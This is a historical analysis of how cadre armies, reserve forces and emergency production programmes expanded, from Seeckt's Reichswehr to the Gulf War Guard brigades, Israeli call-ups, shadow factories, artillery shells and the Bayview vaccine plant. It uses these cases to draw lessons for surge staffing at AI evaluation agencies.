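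Even after its earlier preparation, Germany therefore needed about six years of rapid growth to build an army that could win a short campaign while making many mistakes. The growth was thinly disguised until Hitler publicly rejected the treaty in March 1935. Skinner credits the small army's leadership culture, which persuasively explains how junior officers behaved in 1940. It explains less about the outcome, since the Soviet army also attacked Poland from the east and the French and British stayed largely inactive while the Germans retrained. His account also shows the danger of training a cadre too narrowly. Seeckt's successor cut general education from the staff officers' course to make room for tactics, and the graduates were superb technicians who knew little about the economics or politics of a long war.

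### Soviet skeleton divisions

In the early 1980s the Soviet ground forces had about 1.8 million active-duty soldiers in more than 200 divisions and many supporting units, according to the CIA's *Manning Practices and Patterns in Soviet Ground Force Units* (1983). This was far too few to fill them. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Ground Forces Reserve Systems* (1983) sorts the divisions by how fully they were manned. The divisions the Soviets called "ready" had more than half of their wartime strength. Another 39 divisions had 25 to 40 percent, and others had 5 to 25 percent. About 25 divisions consisted of stored equipment, and each of these needed at least 10,000 reservists before it could take the field.

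The reservists who filled out the divisions were former conscripts. Every unit discharged some of its soldiers twice a year, and local military offices kept lists of them and assigned them to nearby divisions. The agency estimated that the Soviets needed about two and a half million reservists, and thought that enough men had left the forces in the previous five years to meet that need. It also estimated that a nearly full division could mobilise in a day and a half and an empty one in about ten days.

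The skeleton divisions kept their infantry and tank crews at higher strength than their engineers, artillery and supply troops, so few technicians passed into the reserve each year. A full mobilisation would have called up many specialists who had last served more than five years earlier. A reserve of former staff always has this weakness, because it can contain only the kinds of people the permanent force used to employ. Some local offices filled the gaps only on paper. One man from the Odessa region learned at a call-up that he was listed as a medic, though nobody had trained him as one.

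Reserve training did little to help. The law required regular training, but the CIA found that few reservists came back more than once, and that most of those who did spent their time maintaining equipment or bringing in the harvest. The most common real training was an alert, which tested whether men could assemble on time but taught them nothing about their jobs. Commanders usually warned their subordinates in advance so that everyone would pass. Units almost always failed the few surprise alerts, and their commanders often lost their posts. Divisions that relied heavily on reservists mobilised fully only about once every five years.

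The Soviet leadership does not seem to have trusted divisions filled out with reservists. Few of the troops that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 were reservists, and the army gave units extra training before they went in. It did mobilise reservists for Afghanistan, but replaced them with trained conscripts in 1980 before its units went on the offensive. The CIA took this as a sign that Soviet commanders thought poorly of their reservists. That is likely, though reservists also have jobs and families, which makes them awkward to keep in a long war of choice. The CIA had judged earlier (1982) that calling men up quickly did not turn a "not ready" division into a cohesive one. The division still had to train, which the agency expected to take several months on some fronts.

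All of this is one side's intelligence about the other, pieced together from émigrés, classified Soviet writings and computer simulation. It is consistent with what Russia did later. After the army performed clumsily in a short war with Georgia in 2008, the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, abolished almost all the skeleton units and a large share of the officers' posts. He wanted a smaller force of brigades that could fight without waiting for reservists.

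In September 2022, with its army in Ukraine short of men, Russia called up about 300,000 reservists. Most of the units built to receive them no longer existed, and many of the officers who might have trained them were at the front or dead. Draft offices working from bad records summoned men who were too old or too ill, as President Putin publicly admitted. Some were in combat within weeks. The reservists helped hold the line that winter but suffered heavy casualties. The Soviet record gives little reason to think that Russia would have done much better if it had kept its skeleton divisions. It lacked spare trainers, and a division with only a few overworked officers would not have supplied many.

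### The draft and the factories behind past expansions

The US Army War College argued in 2014 that the country could no longer expand a smaller army in an emergency, as planners assumed in official documents. Past growth, it said, had relied on a draft, spare industrial capacity and a large network of training bases. The draft had ended and the other two had shrunk. Most of any new growth would have to come from the reserves, which American governments had usually avoided calling on. Gentile and colleagues agree about the draft, noting that today's army has no plan for mass conscription or mass volunteering.

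The college's figures support this. With a draft, the army grew fortyfold in six years. In the Vietnam War, again with a draft but mostly without the reserves, it grew from 969,000 to 1.57 million, and units at home suffered because they had to supply replacements for men on one-year tours. After 2001, with volunteers only, it grew from 480,000 to a peak of 569,000 during two wars. This was an increase of less than a fifth, and not all of it was new troops, according to the college. The comparison is not quite fair, since the army was not asked to raise 8 million soldiers in 2001. Still, the later expansion was slow and modest for an organisation with a large recruiting service and a great deal of money.

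The lack of conscription is the most serious difference between an AI evaluation agency and a cadre army. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel anyone to join, and the people they want to recruit have better-paid work. Industrial capacity matters less. An army that doubles in size needs twice as many rifles, and in 1943 an inspector watched American recruits practise bayonet drill with sticks. Evaluators can also run short of computing power and access to models, but a second copy of a testing program costs nothing.

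A small agency's size makes it easier to expand. Growing from 20 people to 60 takes 40 volunteers, and finding them is easier than passing a draft, provided that somebody has asked them in advance.

### Where soldiers and expert civilians differ

Recruits arrived knowing nothing about their jobs, and the army spent most of the 44 weeks training them as soldiers and then as teams. A security researcher or a biologist joining an AI evaluation already knows the harder half of the work. In McNair's two columns, training took 17 fewer weeks when fillers had already trained elsewhere, which gives a rough idea of how much time prior knowledge saves. The teamwork is also simpler, because two people reading transcripts can work in separate buildings, whereas infantry had to trust artillery crews to drop shells just ahead of them.

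McNair's instructors had manuals, and a rifle drill stayed correct all year, so a sergeant one lesson ahead of his class could teach it. AI evaluators have no settled manual, and their tests can go out of date between one model and the next. They should therefore not expect to reach a ratio of one leader to ten newcomers, except for work as routine as running fixed tests. Unlike soldiers, evaluators can also resign, and AI companies may offer them three times the pay.

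The human failures of cadre armies apply to AI safety staffing better than their numbers do. A laboratory or ministry asked to lend people in a crisis has the same motive as an American colonel in 1943 to send those it will miss least. The scarce staff will probably be those who can run an eight-person assessment, the equivalent of battalion commanders, and no short course produces them. Seeckt's remedy looks easy enough to copy. Every junior evaluator would practise leading an assessment, and every senior one would practise running several. Drills would need to be unannounced and include real work, because otherwise the agency would learn only how quickly people answer their phones.

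### The armies that ran out of time

The American and German expansions are famous because they ended in victories, at least for a while, but both had help that no planner can count on. The United States had 27 months between the German invasion of Poland and the attack on Pearl Harbor, then most of another year before its soldiers met German ones on land, while other countries did the fighting. Even so, the War College points out that American and British resources together were too small to win quickly. Germany's neighbours let it march into the Rhineland in 1936 with an army that was not ready. If France had responded, the hundred-thousand-man army would now be a standard example of a cadre expanded too fast.

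Poland and France also used cadres, and both were defeated. Poland delayed its general mobilisation in 1939 at its allies' request, and many units were still assembling when the Germans attacked. France built much of its wartime army by filling out reserve divisions around a few regular officers. One of these, the 55th, defended the river Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. It had spent much of the winter digging fortifications instead of training, and it collapsed in about a day. The French system was similar in design to the American one, but the American divisions had a year or more to become useful before anyone attacked them. An agency that faces a new generation of models every four months is closer to the French position.

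## Whether reserves were ready when called

Armies estimate in peacetime how long each reserve unit would need before it could fight, but they rarely have to test these estimates. The United States had to in 1990, when it called up three National Guard combat brigades for the Gulf War. Each brigade had an official estimate, and government auditors went to watch the training.

### The brigades that missed the war

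The National Guard's part-time soldiers train for about 39 days a year. In the 1980s the US Army wanted more divisions without more full-time soldiers, so it formed some divisions from two full-time brigades and one Guard brigade. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, two of these divisions went to the Gulf with other full-time brigades in place of their Guard brigades. Those two Guard brigades, and a third from another division, were not called up until November and December.

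One of the three National Guard brigade commanders had reported that his brigade needed 28 days of training to be ready, and the other two had reported 40. The full-time officers who took over the training did not believe them and drew up plans of 91, 106 and 135 days, according to *National Guard* (1991), the main audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The Army certified only one brigade as ready, the 48th from Georgia, and that took 90 days. None of the three left the United States.

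Much of the trouble arose because other people had done the brigades' work in peacetime. State civilian employees maintained the tanks and fighting vehicles, which kept them in good order but gave the brigades' own mechanics little chance to learn. At the Army's main training centre, in the California desert, only about half of one brigade's tracked vehicles were usable on average, compared with 85 to 90 percent in full-time units. Mechanics removed engines that worked. Supply clerks who had never used the Army's ordering system asked for parts for the wrong tank. An AI evaluation reserve could easily have the same problem if permanent engineers keep the testing software running in quiet years, because the fillers will then have to repair it for the first time during a crisis.

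The most quoted finding, that about a third of the soldiers could not deploy because of their teeth, is weaker than it sounds. In one brigade, more than half of these soldiers had missing records or an overdue examination, and a general could waive many of the other cases.

The number of trainers needed is harder to discount. The Army assigned nearly 9,000 full-time personnel to the three brigades, more than one for every two soldiers they were training. The example team of 20 experts needed only one full-time teacher for every four newcomers. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because 4,100 of the 9,000 were the desert centre's whole military staff, who helped for two months and supplied a mock Iraqi regiment. But the 4th Infantry Division lent so many officers and sergeants that its own training shrank to individual drills. Divisions in the Second World War had suffered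 similar setbacks when soldiers were taken from them.

The 90 days don't show how long a Guard brigade needs to get ready. The Army had no written standard for readiness, so they are only the time one brigade took, with extraordinary help, to satisfy one general. Even then, only about half of its tank and fighting-vehicle crews had met the gunnery standard. Some Guard members suspected that the Army was using a double standard to keep them out of the war. GAO's *Army Training* (1992) makes that less likely, since the full-time brigades that went instead were better on almost every objective measure. The Guard brigades might still have been good enough, because the Iraqi army collapsed in a ground war of about four days.

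An earlier call-up would probably have produced at least one usable brigade. GAO's *Army National Guard* (1995) reports that the brigades would have needed another 24 days after training before they could leave. If the 48th had started in mid-August, it could have left in early December, more than a month before the bombing began. The general in charge blamed the delay on a law that limited reservists to 180 days of active duty. An estimate of 28 or 40 days also makes waiting look harmless.

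### How the estimates came out too low

The commanders were mostly following the rules. According to *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Davis, 1992), they could count a post as filled even if its holder had not trained for it. One brigade reported 86 percent of its posts filled, but only 79 percent of those soldiers had the right skills, so about 68 percent of the posts had a qualified soldier. Commanders could also list old equipment as a substitute for new and leave out some kinds of equipment.

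Tests were often too easy. One brigade had used the same outdated firing range so often that its crews knew where the targets would be and scored well without learning to find them. Testing an AI model on questions it has already seen has the same flaw. Annual evaluations lasted two weeks, and some infantry battalions never practised at night.

Better information was available from July 1990, when the 48th trained at the desert centre four months before its call-up. The full-time officers used the results to write their 91-day plan, but the official estimate did not reflect them. GAO's *Army Training* (1991), published that February before the brigades had finished training, warned that such evaluations were not always reliable. The Defense Department replied that its policies were already adequate.

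From 1991 the Army instead asked Guard brigades to master the work of platoons, units of a few dozen soldiers, and to leave larger manoeuvres until after a call-up. This narrower goal was sensible, but the results were poor. In 1993 the platoons in seven of the best-resourced brigades had mastered only a seventh of their essential tasks. The brigades were also losing 23 percent of their people a year. At that rate, fewer than half of those trained in one year would still be there three years later.

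Part of the problem was that nobody had decided which tasks mattered most. Brigades had lists of 6 to 19 essential tasks, with hundreds of smaller tasks under them, and about a fifth of the companies tried to train for too many tasks or for less important ones. In 1995 the Army cut the lists to three tasks: attack, defend, and advance to find the enemy. It also lowered the pass mark from full training in every critical task to full or partial training in 70 percent of them. The shorter list was probably an improvement, but the lower pass mark makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

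Ten years after the Gulf War, brigades were still too optimistic. Another audit, GAO's *Army National Guard* (2000), found that they expected to need 42 days or less to get ready, when the evidence pointed to 70 or 80. Some officials said they felt pressure to stay within 42 days because a higher figure would earn a low readiness rating.

### Why smaller units left sooner

The Defense Department complained, with some justification, that GAO had concentrated on three failures and overstated their importance. In the same war, 297 Guard units with about 37,000 soldiers deployed to the Gulf region, on average 31 to 33 days after their call-up. Most were support units such as hospitals and transport companies, but they also included two artillery brigades.

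GAO attributes the difference to complexity. A combat brigade has to coordinate tanks, infantry, artillery, aircraft, engineers and supplies while an enemy tries to stop it, and the Army considered this its hardest leadership task. Part-time soldiers cannot learn it in 39 days a year, especially when administration can take up to half that time. A truck company has far less to coordinate, and its drivers may do similar work in civilian life. Smaller combat units also did well. The Marine Corps placed reserve companies inside full-time regiments, which already had working headquarters to direct them.

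The 31-day figure measures the support units' departure, though, not their skill. Nobody tested them in the mock battles that exposed the brigades' weaknesses, and Davis told Congress that many of them had the same problems, including weak leaders and people in the wrong jobs. The support units may simply have had more room for error.

The Army also nearly ran out of some types of support units during the Gulf War. According to GAO's *Army Force Structure* (1992), it sent 72 percent of its truck companies to support a quarter of its combat forces, and used virtually all of its postal units and several other types. Other countries lent more than 4,000 trucks. If a second war had started that winter, the Army would have had few of these reservists left to call, however ready they were. AI evaluators could also be in short supply if two companies release alarming models in the same month.

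The brigades' experience is another reason to give AI safety reservists self-contained work under permanent leaders. Forty reservists who had to organise themselves into a new laboratory would resemble a combat brigade. Splitting them into ten groups of four, each attached to an experienced evaluator, would be closer to the Marine companies.

### The cadre divisions that never formed

Even before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Washington was considering a different kind of reserve as the Soviet threat faded. In *CBO Testimony*, Reischauer (1990), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, suggested divisions with a permanent core of about 3,000 officers and senior sergeants as a cheap way to keep the ability to rebuild. In a war, people who had left active duty within the previous 18 months would fill the other places.

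Later that year the Defense Department included two cadre divisions in its plans, both in the National Guard and staffed at about 20 percent of wartime strength. By late 1992 the Army intended to give each division 11,500 people, more than 70 percent of wartime strength. GAO judged that the increase of roughly 8,000 people per division would eliminate the savings in personnel costs that had been the reason for having cadres.

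The extra people in a full division would have saved little time. The Army believed that any Guard division, even a full one, would need a year of training after a call-up. Holcomb estimated that a well-supported cadre division could also be ready within a year, compared with up to two years for a new armoured or mechanised division. His estimate may be generous, since he was arguing for cadres, but the Defense Department by then expected five years' warning of a major war in Europe, which left time to fill an almost empty division.

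GAO does not explain why the divisions grew. Congress was blocking more than half of the Army's proposed reserve cuts at the time, and large cadre divisions would have provided positions for some of the reservists it kept. If that was the reason, AI agencies should expect similar pressure to fill the empty posts in a small core, with each addition looking reasonable on its own.

GAO's *Army Reserve Forces* (1991) advised the Army to test cadres at several sizes, in both support and combat units, before relying on them. The Army dropped the idea after a 1993 defence review found no need for it, so the United States has no modern test of a cadre division.

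### Where the fillers would come from

The idea returned during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published Christopher Ordowich's doctoral dissertation on it. He noted that the Pentagon had begun to plan for long wars in which units take turns overseas. A unit whose turn comes in the third year does not have to be ready in the first month. The Army could therefore keep such units as cadres and fill them once the war had begun.

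Ordowich found that this could save billions of dollars a year but would add some military risk. The main obstacle was finding enough junior soldiers. Higher recruiting alone could not fill cadre units if the Army mobilised more than one combat unit a year. He considered calling up former soldiers or paying bonuses to current reservists. Both would need large changes in personnel policy and could reduce the savings. Bonuses would also take people from units that might need them.

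The Individual Ready Reserve is a list of people who have left active service but whom the government can still recall. Most receive no pay and no training. The Army used only 4 percent of them in the wars after 2001, according to Larson and Hill in War Room, even though they already knew the job and so seemed ideal for filling vacancies. The list also shrank from more than 300,000 people in 1985 to just over 100,000 in 2009, because a smaller army produces fewer former soldiers.

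The 4 percent reflects willingness to use the list more than the skill of the people on it. Governments dislike ordering a veteran with a job and small children back to war. Those who do return also need teachers. During the Gulf War, the Army called up about 5,000 reserve instructors to give people on the list refresher training, according to a separate audit, GAO's *Army Force Structure*.

An AI evaluation body would find it even harder to build a list of former staff. A team of 20 that loses a fifth of its people each year would produce four former evaluators a year, so it would need ten years to reach 40. The earliest of them would have left before most of the current tools existed. CAISI could not build a reserve this way, so it would have to train outsiders, perhaps through short paid placements, and ask them to agree in advance to come back.

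### The queue for training

Even willing, well-prepared reservists can be delayed after they are called up. Linick, Mikolic-Torreira and colleagues (2019), in *A Throughput-Based Analysis of Army Active Component/Reserve Component Mix for Major Contingency*, built two computer models of the process from call-up to departure. Their scenario was a sudden war that needed 14 combat brigades and their support, about 176,000 soldiers, within 20 weeks.

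In the models' baseline case, the reserves supplied 45,000 people, according to Army Times. The most pessimistic assumptions gave 25,000 and the most optimistic 140,000. This range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but the models are more useful for comparing what affects the number. Calling people up early had by far the largest effect, ahead of opening training sites faster. Starting eight weeks before the first deployments could nearly double the reserve contribution.

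Large units delayed the training of other units. Only two bases could train a reserve combat brigade, and only one could train an aviation brigade. Each base could train only one brigade at a time, and no other kind of unit could train there meanwhile. Linick and colleagues recommend sending small, quickly trained units through first and leaving the brigades for later in the war. They also recommend keeping a limited group of reserve units at high readiness, because even small units would have trouble deploying in the first month or two without an early call-up.

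The study left out costs, as NGAUS's *Army Should Rethink How it Deploys Guard, Reserve for Major Contingencies* points out. NGAUS, the National Guard's association, has an interest in the question because the Army had recently been giving some Guard brigades more training days so they could deploy sooner. The models also depend on experts' guesses about training times, which the Gulf War gives some reason to distrust.

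The same queue could form outside an AI laboratory. If an agency could clear, equip and set up five people a week, forty fillers would take eight weeks to bring in, even if all of them were former evaluators. That is half of the four months between model generations. The agency should start with the people who can begin work soonest, rather than make them wait behind a specialist whose clearance is complicated. It could also complete the clearances in advance, which would add a yearly cost but remove most of the queue.

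### Israel's yearly call-ups

Israel depends on reservists more than almost any other country, and it has used them in several wars. Holcomb describes the system in the early 1990s. Men served for three years and stayed in the reserves afterwards. They were called up every year until they were 39 and had shorter service after that. About 50,000 of the army's 500,000 members were permanent staff. These permanent staff held every command at division level and above, and each reserve unit also had a large group of permanent officers and sergeants.

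Israeli rules allowed up to 35 days of service a year for ordinary soldiers and 42 for officers, close to the American Guard's 39, but the two forces spent the time differently. American reservists trained on 11 scattered weekends and in one two-week block. Israeli reservists served on active duty, usually for 45 to 60 days in practice, and had started with three years of full-time experience. An AI reserve with only ten days a year would probably do better to spend them in one block on a real assessment than on monthly seminars.

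Israel's reserves faced their hardest test in October 1973. Israel had planned on about two days' warning, but its intelligence service thought war unlikely until the last moment, and the full call-up began only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Reserve tanks started reaching the Golan Heights within about a day and helped the outnumbered full-time brigades there to hold on. Many crews went forward with strangers because commanders could not wait for whole units to assemble. Some tanks left the depots without machine guns or properly adjusted sights. The attack came on Yom Kippur, which made the call-up easier because most reservists were at home or in synagogue and the roads were empty.

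In October 2023, after the Hamas attack, Israel called up about 300,000 reservists within days. More people reported to many units than the units had places for. Equipment was again a weakness, and some soldiers relied on donated helmets and body armour. Reservists had almost three weeks before the main ground offensive in Gaza, and many units spent that time training. By then Israel had cut yearly reserve duty to about half its old level, so regular practice explains this response less well than the one in 1973. The shock of the attack probably mattered more. Turnout fell over the next two years as the army repeatedly called up the same people.

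Israel's record is evidence that a practised reserve can assemble very fast and fight. But this evidence comes from battles and memoirs, and nobody measured Israeli reservists against full-time units as GAO measured the Guard. Israel is also small, has conscription and faces threats its citizens can see. An evaluation agency can copy Israel's permanent commanders and blocks of practice, but its reservists are unlikely to leave good jobs as readily for a new AI model as they would for an invasion.

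### Germany's paired battalions

West Germany's army tried to give its skeleton units experienced people without keeping a separate group for the purpose. In one design, which Holcomb describes as a test model, it paired a battalion that was almost full in peacetime with one that had 12 to 16 percent of its people. On mobilisation, the army would divide the regular soldiers between the two and add reservists, so that each battalion was about half regular and half reserve. One officer commanded both in peacetime. When they separated, he would take the skeleton battalion and his deputy the other.

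The last detail is clever because it gives the weaker unit the more experienced commander, whereas an American colonel asked to supply a cadre in 1943 could keep his best people. The deputy also knows years in advance which job he will have. But the army loses its one ready battalion until the two new ones settle down, which is Larson and Hill's objection to splitting units.

Another German plan avoided some of this by keeping spare companies. One battalion in each brigade had only a commander, a sergeant, five junior soldiers and a full set of equipment. The other battalions each had an extra company, and in a war three of these would join the nearly empty battalion. A fourth company, 60 percent reservists, would handle command and support. The soldiers in each transferred company would already know each other, and the battalions they left would keep their normal strength. Like Calhoun's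 surplus officers, the extra companies cost money every year.

Germany never had to use either plan in a war. GAO compared several countries' reserves in 1991 and thought such mixtures worth studying. It also noted simpler practices abroad. Some armies placed reservists in the jobs they had done on active duty, and some gave less training to people whose service was recent or whose civilian work was similar. In the American Guard, about a quarter of each year's recruits were former soldiers who had to learn a new speciality.

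Under the paired design, an AI agency would give every senior evaluator a deputy and name both in its plan for the expanded staff. The agency could test the arrangement by sending a senior evaluator away for two weeks to run an assessment with fillers while the deputy ran the usual team. An outside examiner should time both teams and check their findings, because the Guard's experience suggests that leaders will give short estimates if their ratings depend on them.

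## How fast wartime and emergency production grew

An army that calls people up also has to equip them, and factories leave clearer records than training camps, including the dates when a weapon was ordered and when the first usable one was ready. These dates help separate what people can prepare by spending money in quiet years from what takes time however much they spend.

### American weapons in the First World War

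The United States had the world's largest industrial economy when it declared war on Germany in April 1917. At the armistice 19 months later, its army in France had about 3,500 artillery pieces, of which fewer than 500 were American-made, by the War Department's count. France had supplied most of the others. American factories were trying to copy French guns but struggled with the recoil mechanism, which needed more precise machining than most had ever attempted. American-built tanks arrived only after the fighting ended.

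Aircraft production went slightly better. Congress voted $640 million for aircraft in July 1917, and engineers adapted a British bomber, the DH-4, to take a new American engine. The first left the factory in February 1918, and by October American plants were making about 1,100 a month. Even so, only about a quarter of the planes that American squadrons received at the front were made in the United States.

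Rifle production was a success. Three American factories had been making a rifle for the British army, and the US Army had them alter it to fire American cartridges. The new version appeared in August 1917, four months after the US declared war, and the factories made more than two million by the armistice. British orders had already paid for the factories' tools and given their workers experience.

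The Allies had guns to spare but were short of men, so the American army could fight with borrowed weapons. CAISI can similarly use UK AISI's software, much of which is free, but it could not count on borrowing British evaluators, who would be busy with the same new model.

### Factories prepared before the Second World War

Britain began earlier the next time. In 1936 the Air Ministry started paying for "shadow" factories, which car makers would run so that they could learn to build aircraft and engines before a war. Austin's first bomber, a Fairey Battle, flew about two years later, when the type was already obsolete. The ministry kept ordering Battles, partly to hold the new workforces together, and Austin built more than a thousand. The Germans shot Battles down in large numbers over France in May 1940. The same factory went on to build better aircraft, so the money was not all wasted.

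Construction of the biggest shadow factory, at Castle Bromwich near Birmingham, began in July 1938 under the car maker Lord Nuffield, who promised 60 Spitfires a week from April 1940. By mid-May he had delivered none. The plant had excellent machine tools, but local workers lacked the skills to make the Spitfire's metal skin, and the managers had ignored the designers' drawings and tooling in favour of their own. The government handed the plant to Vickers, the parent company of the Spitfire's designers, which sent in experienced managers and workers. The plant produced ten Spitfires in June, 56 in September and eventually 320 a month. Some of the June aircraft must have been nearly finished when Vickers arrived, but the quick recovery suggests that the plant had mainly lacked people who knew how to build the aircraft.

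The United States tried a cheaper approach. From 1938 the Army could place "educational orders", small peacetime contracts that paid a firm to buy special tools, work out each production step and make a few hundred of a weapon. The Army wanted the firm to learn how to make the weapons more than it wanted the weapons themselves. Congress at first allowed only $2 million a year, enough for six orders of items such as searchlights and gas masks. Winchester received an order in the spring of 1939 for 500 of the Army's new M1 rifles. It received a full contract that autumn and began deliveries around the end of 1940.

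So a firm that had practised still needed about 15 months. An unpractised firm would probably have needed longer, but how much longer is unknown, because the Army gave these practice orders to capable firms that might have learned quickly anyway. Congress enlarged the programme in 1939. By the following summer the Army was placing real orders on a huge scale, and practice orders no longer mattered much.

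Ford had not practiced building bombers before it agreed to mass-produce the B-24 at Willow Run, near Detroit. Work on the site began in April 1941, and the government spent roughly $100 million on the plant. The first complete Ford-built bomber appeared in September 1942, and only a few dozen followed that year. Workers were hard to keep because there was little housing nearby. Ford had also cut expensive steel dies, as it would for a car whose design stayed the same all year, but the Army kept changing the bomber. Output improved once the Army agreed to keep the design fixed for long production runs and make its changes elsewhere.

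By the spring of 1944 Willow Run was building more than 400 bombers a month. By the end of that year the Army had stopped B-24 production at three other plants because it needed fewer of them. An evaluation agency that automates its tests on a large scale similarly risks building capacity it soon won't need, since AI models change at least as often as bombers did.

### Artillery shells since 2022

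An artillery shell is far simpler than a bomber, and the United States had never stopped making shells. The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* describes how the 155-millimetre shell, the standard Western size, is made. Steel rods go from Ohio to two Pennsylvania plants, which forge them into shell bodies. The bodies then go to Iowa to be filled with explosive. Plants in Virginia and Tennessee make most of the propellant and charges.

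When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 155mm shells a month. The Army wanted 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), which draws on an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general. The auditors called the shells' metal bodies, which four plants make, the limiting factor (Army Times, 2026).

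| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Together, these plants made about 46,000 bodies a month, 10,000 more than the monthly output of finished shells. Either a later production step was also holding up output, or the two figures measure different things. Scranton is a working plant with long experience, but it fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment.

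The Army ordered the Mesquite production lines in November 2022 and has spent $469 million on them. The contractor, General Dynamics, adapted machinery designed for an older shell to make the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew this was risky but expected it to be faster than waiting for new machines, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). The plant opened in May 2024 and had not made one acceptable shell body by March 2026. General Dynamics had been making the same part at Scranton for 20 years, but that experience did not make up for the wrong machines. The company is now replacing them, reportedly with $200 million of its own money.

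Official forecasts stayed optimistic for a long time. In June 2025 the Army expected to miss its goal by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). A month later, Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed till spring* that output had been stuck at 40,000 shells a month for nearly a year. The new target was mid-2026. The Army now proposes to accept 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and get another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028.

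American shell stocks have fallen by more than 3.6 million since Russia's invasion, mostly through donations to Ukraine. Replacing them at 36,000 a month would take more than eight years, even if no more were used.

European factories can forge shells faster than the chemical industry can fill them with explosives, according to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a plant-by-plant record on a specialist defence site. One Polish plant makes about 10,000 tonnes of TNT a year and is among the few large producers in NATO. EU funding for explosives production includes €66.7 million to more than double output at the Norwegian firm Chemring Nobel, according to the European Commission (2025).

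The German company Rheinmetall has the largest programme. It broke ground on a new plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later (Fiorenza, 2025, *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*). Its chief executive promised 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. The first shipment to Ukraine left in July 2026 and contained a few tens of thousands of shells at most.

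That same month, Rheinmetall (2026) still aimed to make 1.5 million shells a year across all its plants by 2030, a target it had once set for 2027. In November it cut the plan to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Three weeks before that, it had lowered its sales forecast, partly because it expected customers to accept finished batches of ammunition late.

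Some governments have only recently placed their orders. In August 2025, the US Army signed a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*, 2025). France waited until 12 November 2026 to order an increase from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year, and its supplier has until 2029 to reach that rate (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026). Both governments took longer to decide than some of the factories took to build.

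### Vaccine plants on standby

The US government has also paid to keep factories ready for emergencies. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the virus reached most Americans before the vaccine did. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired two companies and a university to set up plants that could deliver at least 50 million doses within four months of a new flu pandemic. Between emergencies, the plants were to help other firms develop drugs and vaccines. They could also take commercial work if they gave up the space when HHS asked for it.

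GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) distinguishes capacity, meaning buildings and infrastructure, from capability, meaning the materials, quality control and worker skills needed to make a product reliably and in quantity. The distinction also applies to AI evaluation. HHS bought plenty of capacity, but it had no dedicated funding to give the plants regular work, and outside manufacturers were slow to bring any. As a result, the plants produced only small batches before 2020. An internal HHS review concluded that this lack of work had kept them from developing the capability to produce quickly on a large scale.

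One of the plants was Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore. In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson coronavirus vaccines. The contract required the company to keep its reserved space ready for manufacturing. Government inspectors had already found in April that employees weren't trained for their specific jobs. Production began in late July anyway, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

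Emergent staffed the plant with many temporary workers, and acknowledged that summer that most of them had "little or no pharmaceutical experience". That autumn it threw out seven batches of vaccine contaminated with microbes. Teams that AstraZeneca sent to help blamed the problem partly on poor cleaning. In March 2021 Emergent notified HHS that it had cross-contaminated the two vaccines, spoiling millions of doses. The government stopped production from April to July and cancelled the contract in November, after paying $330 million.

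Regulators released more than 180 million doses from Bayview. About 390 million others had been wasted by May 2022, and in August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported that another 135 million were unusable, so only about a quarter of what the plant made was fit to use. Of the wasted doses, 60 million expired while regulators were holding them for checks.

Idleness was only one cause. A senior Emergent executive had warned colleagues about the company's quality systems for years, and employees removed warning tags from suspect batches just before an inspection. A better-run company might have coped, but the government knew about the defects before it signed the contract, and it had few other plants it could use in a pandemic.

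### Why idle plants fail on first use

The table compares the programmes by the time that passed after the order, or after work on the site began.

| Programme | First output | Full output | Cost | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles for the US Army, 1917 | 4 months | about a year | about $26 a rifle | agreeing on common parts |
| DH-4 bombers, 1917 | 7 months | 15 months | part of $640 million | redrawing the design |
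| Castle Bromwich, 1938 | 23 months | about 5 years | several million pounds | skilled workers and managers |
| Willow Run, 1941 | 17 months | 3 years | roughly $100 million | workers and design changes |
| Bayview, 2020 | 2 months | never reliable | $330 million paid | trained staff and quality control |
| Mesquite, 2022 | none after 40 months | none | $469 million | machinery for an older shell |
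| Unterlüß, 2024 | 15 months (tests) | planned for 2027 | about €500 million | probably explosives |

Only the rifle factories and Bayview produced anything within four months, the assumed gap between AI model generations. Both started with buildings and equipment. But the rifle workers had recently made almost the same product, while most people at Bayview had never made a vaccine in quantity. Standby buildings save time, since a new vaccine plant would have taken years to build, but at Bayview they also let people start work before they were ready.

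Gaps in the cleaning routine and errors in the manual go unnoticed in an idle plant because they do no damage until production starts. Then they all appear within the same few weeks, while customers are waiting. People are even harder to keep on standby than plants. Good engineers rarely stay where there is nothing to make, and those who stay get no more practice at solving problems than the Guard brigades' mechanics had before 1990.

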